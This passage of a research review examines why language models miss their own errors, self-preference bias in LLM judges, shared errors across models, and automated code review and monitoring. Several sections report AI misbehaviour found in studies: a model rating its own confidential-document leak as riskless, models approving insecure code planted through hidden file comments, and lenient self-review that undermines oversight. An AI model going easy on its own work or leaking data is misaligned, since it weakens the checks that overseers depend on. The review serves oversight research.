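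Models can also correct more of their own errors without any training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the average blind spot of the 14 models fell by 89.3%. Their average success on GSM8K-SC rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they achieved when the error was in the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised it to about 60%.

These results show that the models could correct many of the errors, but not that adding "Wait" is a good way to check an answer. Every item in the tests contains an error, so a model that treated everything it had written as suspect would do well. The tests therefore don't measure how often a model would reject correct answers, and Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected many of its own correct solutions.

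Tsui also examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent the text it has read. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of each error, both when the error was in the model's turn and when it was in the user's, and averaged the differences. This gave a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to whose turn contains the error. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction, towards the user's turn, while the model processed an error in its own reply.

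On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama's success from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Shifting Llama's activations by the same amount in a random direction had almost no effect. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone but usually also worked on the other two sets. It explains only part of the blind spot, because even the strongest shift left both models well below their success with the user's errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

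### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot appears when an error grows inside the model as it writes. Let *h* be the model's internal state after each piece of text. The matrix *J* for a step describes how a small change in the previous state changes the next one. Multiplying these matrices over all *T* steps gives the effect of an early change on the final state:

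*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*_T

The *spectral radius* of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. If ρ is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly makes any small change die out. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error in its own text then never fades. They argue that an error from the user enters as fixed text, so the model can judge it from outside.

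They report that two models without reasoning training, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two reasoning models, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and QwQ-32B, had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. The four models differ in training as well as size, so these figures don't show the effect of scale.

There is good reason to doubt the theory. In Tsui's experiments, Tsui supplied the error as fixed text in both positions, so the model never generated it. The difference the theory depends on was therefore absent from the results it is meant to explain.

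Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of why "Wait" triggers correction contradicts the rest of their theory. They claim that a word triggers correction if its effect on the model's state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and they explain Tsui's result by assuming that ρ is 0.95. But by their own theorem, a model with that value of ρ has no blind spot to correct.

The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models, but the separate figures for those models average only 36%. The 64.5% is the same as Tsui's average for 14 different models. Until someone else repeats the measurements, they are weak evidence for the theory.

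### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% average comes from errors that Tsui placed in the models' replies. Tsui also tested whether the effect applies to natural errors, using mistakes that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When each model was shown its own mistakes in the user's message, it corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. For one of the tests, the range was 10.5% to 12.5% without the olympiad-level problems.

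Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They are a less clear measure of the attribution effect, because they cover only errors that the models had already failed to correct. Another attempt might have fixed a few of these, whether they were presented as the model's own or as someone else's.

Small models still left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected when the errors were moved into the user's message. For these models, the attribution effect therefore explains much less of the failure to correct than missing knowledge or shared errors do. Larger models might catch more of their mistakes this way, but Tsui did not test any.

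### Separating authorship from position

Tsui's comparison also changes more than the apparent author. When the error is in the user's message, the model gets a new turn and has to respond, whereas after an error in its own reply it can stop or continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the text, and so limits the claims to conversational role.

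Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate code and other actions. In the baseline, the user's message contained the code and asked for a rating. In a second version, the code was in the model's previous turn and the user asked for a rating in a new message, so the model was answering a direct request in both cases. In a third version, the model wrote the code and rated it within one reply.

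One task was to fix issues from real software projects. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen fix that passed the project's tests was rated higher than one that failed. When models rated their own code, this was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the code was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. Ratings of incorrect code rose more than ratings of correct code, so the models were both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart.

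The effect was strongest when the model had actually written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the figure stayed at 0.99 even if the code appeared in Claude's own turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own work in some way. The researchers compared ratings of the same code in different positions, so its quality can't explain the change. The high baseline also shows that the models could tell their good code from their bad code in a fresh prompt.

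Tsui planted errors that the tested model had not written and still found a large blind spot, while Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared for other authors' code. Some of Tsui's blind spot may therefore come from the difference between continuing a reply and answering a message. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and Khullar and colleagues did find shifts for other authors' text in some settings, including computer use, where a model operates software and may open a scam email.

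In a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but as 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. In another test, comments hidden in the files had led models to write insecure code, and models were up to five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared to be their own work.

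Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. This result and Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot can both hold, because the tasks require different skills. Tsui measured whether a model changes course partway through a solution, which reasoning models practise in training, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was rating finished code.

The study gives no clear answer about the effect of model size. Khullar and colleagues write that smaller and open models tend to shift more, but this pattern does not appear in their ranking of the ten models on one task, which was to rate the harmfulness of text the models had not written. A positive figure means a model was more lenient when the text appeared to be its own.

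| Family | Shift in rating, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20B: +0.10; 120B: −0.41 |
| GPT-5 | nano: −1.27; mini: −0.15; full model: −0.65 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku: +0.74; Sonnet 4: −0.79; Opus 4.1: −0.46 |

Only GPT-OSS fits the claim that larger models are less lenient towards themselves, and seven of the ten models judged the text more harshly when it appeared to be their own. The bias is also strongest for text a model actually wrote, so a ranking based on other authors' text does not reliably show how the bias changes with scale.

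### Seeing an earlier answer again

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested whether a model is more likely to keep its answer when it can see what it first answered. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model and answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When the advice favoured the other latitude, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

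Gemma did more than copy its earlier answer. In a separate test, it had to pick the even number out of two, and its first answer was always correct. When the researchers replaced that answer with the wrong one, Gemma switched away from it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place. Even so, about a quarter of the time it kept a wrong answer that appeared to be its own, on a question it could easily answer.

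If the surrounding conversation makes a model lenient, a review in a new conversation should find more flaws. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and the experiment added five errors to each. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, the measure that Lin and colleagues used. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than a review in a fresh session.

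The first version of the paper reported that fresh sessions clearly did better than a single review in the original session. Song withdrew this claim after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's real output. The added errors also weren't the model's own, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest the bias is weakest in such cases.

### Naming the author

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure code in the user's message and changed only the stated author. Telling a model that it had written the code, or that another model had, typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. This effect was much smaller than that of placing the code in the model's own turn.

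The names of particular models can have larger effects. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts under true and false author names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False names moved the share of votes for a post by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

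Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real names also carry a reputation, so these shifts may not come from a model recognising its own name. A later experiment in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with Claude scoring texts higher when they were labelled as a rival's and Gemini scoring them lower. The effect of a name seems to depend on the model version and the text, so it is a poor basis for predicting how larger models will treat their own work.

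## Preference for one's own text and errors that models share

A language model often prefers its own text even when it isn't told who wrote it. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. When the model's answer is worse, most of the preference seems to arise because the model has trouble judging that question, whoever wrote the answers. Separate studies find that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. This could narrow the gap between self-critique and cross-critique by making outside critics worse.

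### Recognising and preferring one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, in a separate prompt, which it had written. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 recognised its own 73.5% of the time.

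Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their recognition of their own summaries above 90%. The trained versions that recognised their own summaries more often also preferred them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. This effect did not clearly appear on the other set or in Llama 2.

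The study did not check whether the preferred summaries were better. Its evidence of bias is only indirect. When two models compared the same pair of summaries, sometimes each preferred its own. A model could also prefer a familiar style without recognising it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that preference does not require recognition, and that the two are hard to separate if a model recognises its text by a feature such as wordiness.

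### Justified and harmful preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate bias from quality. They tested 11 critics with 3 to 72 billion parameters on competition mathematics, factual knowledge and Python code. Each critic compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. They showed each critic every pair in both orders and allowed ties.

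A critic's preference for its own answer is justified if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and a larger share of these preferences was justified. From Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 72B, the justified share rose from 84% to about 97% in mathematics and from 41% to 84% in factual knowledge.

The harmful rate is the share of cases in which the critic prefers its own answer when only the other answer is right. The table gives it as a percentage, averaged over the seven opponents.

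| Critic | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4 | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
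| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer errors but more often favor their own answers when those answers are wrong. The trend is clearest in Qwen2.5, weak in the Llama models on mathematics, and weak overall on code.

The averages probably exaggerate the trend, because they give every opponent equal weight. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter model's harmful rate was 100% against five opponents but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Weak opponents are seldom right where a strong model is wrong, so some of the 100% figures probably rest on very few questions. Against GPT-4o alone, the rates for the five Qwen2.5 models did not rise steadily with size in either mathematics or knowledge. From smallest to largest, they were 36%, 51%, 23%, 33% and 53% in mathematics, and 59%, 14%, 31%, 27% and 21% in knowledge.

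Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For Qwen2.5 72B against the small model Phi-3.5 in mathematics, the paper reports a harmful rate above zero and a justified share of 100%. A single harmful preference would bring the justified share below 100% under the paper's own definitions. The two measures may come from different runs, so small differences in these results mean little.

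### Reasoning before the verdict

The critics in the results above gave their verdicts immediately. When they reasoned step by step first, the harmful rate fell for every model that Chen and colleagues tested this way. In mathematics, it fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5 32B.

Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at greater length, had lower rates still. The table gives the harmful rates of those built on Qwen models.

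| Size | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17.0 | 33.1 | 15.7 |
| 14 billion | 24.0 | 53.1 | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 34.6 | 55.9 | 5.4 |

The rate still rises with model size in mathematics and knowledge, but it falls in code. A critic that reasons at length can trace what a program does on an example, and a larger model may do this more reliably. Reasoning helps less when the model has a fact wrong. These models also had different errors to find, because they judged their own answers rather than those of the Qwen2.5 models.

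### Comparing one's own wrong answer with someone else's

These harmful rates, like the regression in *Verification Mirage*, do not account for the critic having already failed every question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the critic's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a critic chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and another model's 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points are specific to its own answer.

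Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating four earlier studies, including Chen's and Panickssery's. On average, the critics' general uncertainty explained 89.6% of their apparent preference for their own worse answers. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The correction can also reverse the trend with model size. The results below are from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Three other models decided by majority vote whether an answer was worse than a rival answer. The middle column shows the average probability that a Qwen2.5 critic chose its own answer when that answer was worse. The last column shows that probability minus the probability that the critic chose other models' worse answers to the same requests.

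| Size of Qwen2.5 critic | Chose its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger critics chose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of the remaining preference was specific to their own answers. The smallest model was close to guessing, so it treated its own and other models' worse answers alike. At 32 billion parameters, about half of the preference remained after the correction.

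The apparent growth of this bias with scale could still be due to differences in answer quality. The test matches answers on whether they lost to the rival answer, but not on how badly they lost. A large model's losing answers probably lose more narrowly than those of a typical comparison model. If so, even an unbiased critic would choose the large model's answers more often. Matching answers by how narrowly they lost would show whether any bias remains.

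The correction may also remove some of the shared-error effect. If the replacement answer contains the same mistake as the critic's own, the critic may accept both because of the same false belief, which would make the difference zero. A small difference therefore does not show that a model is good at finding its own errors.

With this control, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. The large reductions that Chen and colleagues report may therefore come mostly from critics getting better at spotting wrong answers in general.

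### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Researchers have to correct for this agreement to find out whether the models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer wrongly. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong option in 42% of these cases, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

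Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement is about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Sharing a developer adds 6.6 points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on Helm.

Their measure does not show how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers every question:

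Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose each question has ten options and two models are each right 80% of the time. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.4%. If the two models actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.3. Two models that are each right half the time have the same similarity if they agree on only 49% of questions. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

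Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both of their tests, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains much of the trend.

Both measures treat all wrong options as equally likely, which they rarely are. In the travel-pass problem, 25 is a much more likely mistake than 7, and two unrelated models could easily both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Similarity could then rise even if the models do not share more false beliefs. An outside critic that makes the same mistake will still accept it.

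### How similarity affects outside critics

Goel and colleagues had nine critics judge, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. The critics gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% versus 41% on the multiple-choice version).

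Part of this pattern arises because more accurate models are also more similar to a strong critic. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity remained between 0.35 and 0.65. It fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.42 for the 72-billion version, and from 0.65 for Llama at 8 billion parameters to 0.45 and 0.35 for two 70-billion models. It was 0.65 for both Gemma critics. Similarity therefore usually affected larger critics' marks less, even though larger models tend to resemble each other more. Lu and colleagues likewise found that critics accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own.

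Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked other models' answers against it, rather than asking a model to read and judge them. A model marked against its own answers would get a perfect score. For the other models, any wrong answer that matched the key counted as correct, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the model that supplied the key.

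The method is a useful simplification of a critic that solves the question and accepts only an answer that matches its own. The share of another model's wrong answers that it accepts is then the product of two numbers: how often it also fails those questions, and how often it makes the same mistake when it does. These figures are invented:

| Critic also fails the question | Same mistake when both fail | Other model's wrong answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted | Gap |
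|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 100% | 76 points |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 100% | 64 points |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 100% | 76 points |

In the second row, the gap is narrower only because the outside critic has become worse. In the third, a more capable critic fails fewer of the questions, which cancels the effect of the greater similarity. But if both models improve, the author's remaining errors will be on harder questions, and the critic may fail as many of them as before.

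In Lu and colleagues' study, critics that were better at solving the questions accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. Among those models, greater similarity had not cancelled the benefit of a more capable outside critic. Goel and colleagues warn that it could if models keep becoming more similar. They also warn that a panel of critics would be less useful if its members all missed the same errors.

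### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that should be especially hard to catch through self-critique. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent.

They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of errors.

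This supports the assumption, in the earlier example of slips and false beliefs, that false beliefs cause a larger share of a bigger model's errors. The gap in that example was *c* × *b* × (1 − *s*). Tan and colleagues' result suggests that *b*, the share of errors from false beliefs, rises with scale, which widens the gap. The studies of similarity suggest that *s*, the share of those beliefs that the critic also holds, rises too, which narrows it. If *b* doubled and *c*, the critic's skill, did not change, *s* would have to rise from 50% to 75% to keep the gap the same. None of these studies measures both *b* and *s* in the same models.

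However, a repeated error need not reflect a firm belief. Tan and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. If a model would normally give one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, this setting can raise the first to about 94%. The model would then have about a 40% chance of giving that answer 15 times in a row.

The researchers also tested methods for detecting errors, including a simple form of self-critique that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true". The table shows how often this method would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

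| Model | Science, varying errors | Science, repeated errors | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 62.5% | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 61.6% | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4% | 52.9% | 85.2% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 12B | 76.3% | 66.0% | 85.5% | 75.0% |

Every model was worse at recognising its repeated errors. Qwen2.5 14B did worse on these errors than the 7B version, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's answers did worst, as expected when all the answers agree.

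Other models rarely repeated the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is not directly comparable to the high leaderboard agreement reported by Kim and colleagues, which counts only questions that both models fail. The larger Llama model probably answered many of Qwen's missed questions correctly. Multiple-choice questions also allow fewer distinct wrong answers than questions where the model writes its own answer. An outside critic may therefore have a greater advantage on written answers than the leaderboards suggest.

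### Using a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues then tested whether a second model could help detect repeated errors. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. They trained a second probe on another model's activations as it read the same answer, then combined the two probes' predictions.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions, scored as above. A probe on the model's own activations scored 82.5%.

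| Second model | Second model's activations alone | Both models' activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.4% | 87.9% |

A model from a different family helped only about one point more than one of similar size from the same family. Going from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters within a family added more than three points. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination did not use the smaller model's own activations.

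These results come from one answering model and one set of questions. The probes were also trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and an ordinary critic does not have those labels. The results show that a second model's activations contain useful information about the error, but that model might still accept the answer if asked to judge it.

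## Using a model to check its own work

Whether a check is worth adding depends on how the critic's output is used, because a person can ignore a bad critique but an automatic filter acts on every verdict.

### Four uses of a check

A model can revise its answer before giving it to the user. This helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones, which gets harder as the model's first answers improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If 85% of the first answers are right, a model that corrects 30% of the wrong ones breaks even when it spoils 5.3% of the right ones. If half are right, it breaks even when it spoils 30% of them.

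A critic can also filter several answers to the same question. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if the author model can write another, but a wrong answer that the critic accepts reaches the user. The critic therefore needs a low false acceptance rate.

When the accepted answers become training data, mistakes that vary from one verdict to the next do less harm because they partly cancel out over thousands of examples. If the critic accepts the same error every time, the model being trained learns it, as happened to the 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained on answers a larger model had accepted. Lee and Liang's gains show that the critic doesn't have to be perfect.

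The same risk arises when one critic trains another. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined the scores of many critics and trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce them. The model kept 98.7% of the combined critics' accuracy and used as little as 0.03% of the computation. It presumably also learned any consistent errors in the combined scores.

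A critic has an easier job when it helps a human evaluator, because it only needs to point to something the person can check, such as a line of code or a sentence in the source. False alarms waste the person's time, but a missed flaw does no harm as long as the person keeps looking. This is why critiques could help the contractors in Saunders et al. find more flaws even though some critiques were useless.

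### Automatic review at work

Companies now use automatic critics every day, but most published figures measure what happened to the reviews, not how many errors got through. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, and some people already see human review as a bottleneck.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents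 rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor is lenient, and these figures don't show which.

Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of its research they do. For its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the models used internal records such as Slack messages to rate work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The index put 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February.

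The models rated how much of the work Claude had done, not whether the work contained flaws, so this is not quite self-critique. But a model that overrates Claude's contributions would inflate the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements. That would allow comparisons, but to check whether these ratings are accurate, people or another developer's model would have to rate a sample of the same records.

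METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with AI doing more of the work, but it does not validate the ratings, because it measures the speed of progress and not the share of work that Claude leads.

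Figures from other companies are also hard to interpret. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which 73.8% of automated review comments were marked as resolved, but it warns that closing a comment, or even applying the suggested edit, does not prove that anyone repaired the flaw. In a one-week trial of *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a system that looks for security problems, developers in two production lines accepted more review comments than before, though the rate in one remained low. Acceptance rates also leave out every flaw the critic failed to mention.

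Such omissions may be common. According to the research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), most code changes proposed by AI agents get no review at all, and automatic reviews of them focus more on style than on deeper problems.

### How many wrong code changes closed models accept

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured false acceptance directly. They had three Claude 5.5 models, from the large Opus to the small Haiku, review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests, followed by a check of the labels, showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and a setting controlled their effort.

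| Critic | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Right changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Effort made more difference than size. At high effort, the largest model caught only three more wrong changes than the smallest, at about 15 times the cost. If one incoming change in six is wrong, which is roughly the rate found with the stricter tests for Django, 83.3% of changes are correct without review. High-effort review would raise the share of correct changes among those accepted to 91.2% with Opus and 89.7% with Haiku.

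The critics may have done better than these figures suggest. A Claude model that examined the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request did not require the behaviour the stricter test checked, so accepting some of those changes may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs a similar review before every code upload.

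Shen and colleagues did not separate their results by which agent had written each change, so the results cannot show whether Claude is more lenient towards its own code. No published study of current closed frontier models seems to vary both which model wrote the output and the size of the critic. The *Hard2Verify* comparison used only one model from each developer. The evidence on how the gap between self-critique and cross-critique changes with model size comes from open models and older closed ones.

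### A fresh context or a critic from another family

Starting a new conversation, or presenting the answer as someone else's, removes the attribution effect and takes almost no extra effort. In Khullar and colleagues' study, this alone restored models' ability to tell their good code from their bad code. But it doesn't change what the critic learned in training, so it leaves in place any errors the critic shares with the model that wrote the answer.

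In Shen and colleagues' reviews, the critics had no internet access, but Opus apparently remembered the official solutions to many of the problems. Claude models that examined the reviews judged that this memory played a part in 107 of the 270 by Opus. In those 107, Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong changes (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. Some of the difference could be because the changes in the 107 reviews were harder.

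Asking the same critic again may not help either. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, all 20 verdicts stayed the same.

A critic from another model family addresses shared errors, so Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a critic unlike the author. The critic also has to be good enough at reviewing. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with cross-review on 116 medium and hard programming problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote programs, then each reviewed both sets in a fresh prompt. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

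| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Switching to a reviewer from the other model family helped GPT-5.5's programs and harmed Claude's. When reviewing Claude's programs, GPT-5.5 fixed as many failing ones as Claude did but broke over four times as many working ones. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read by hand, GPT-5.5 tended to replace a working design with a new one, while Claude tended to repair a single fault. The researchers suggest telling the reviewer to decide first whether the program needs changing, but did not test this.

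The stronger model was the better reviewer in both directions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using a different model family from the benefit of using a more capable reviewer. It also measures more than flaw finding, because a reviewer can ignore the draft and solve the problem itself. Claude working alone solved 91.4% of the problems for $0.23 each. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs and Claude reviewed them, the pair solved slightly fewer and cost $0.44 each. One "fix" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the code.

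Self-review helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but didn't help Claude. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. That would match the earlier example of a model that checks its work while solving.

### Choosing a critic for an accurate author

No direct comparison uses two equally capable critics, so this example is invented. The answers come from the larger model in the first section's example, which is right 85% of the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 95% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. A critic of the same size from another family also accepts 95% of the right answers, but only 45% of the wrong ones. Another option is to keep an answer only if both critics accept it. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers.

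| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
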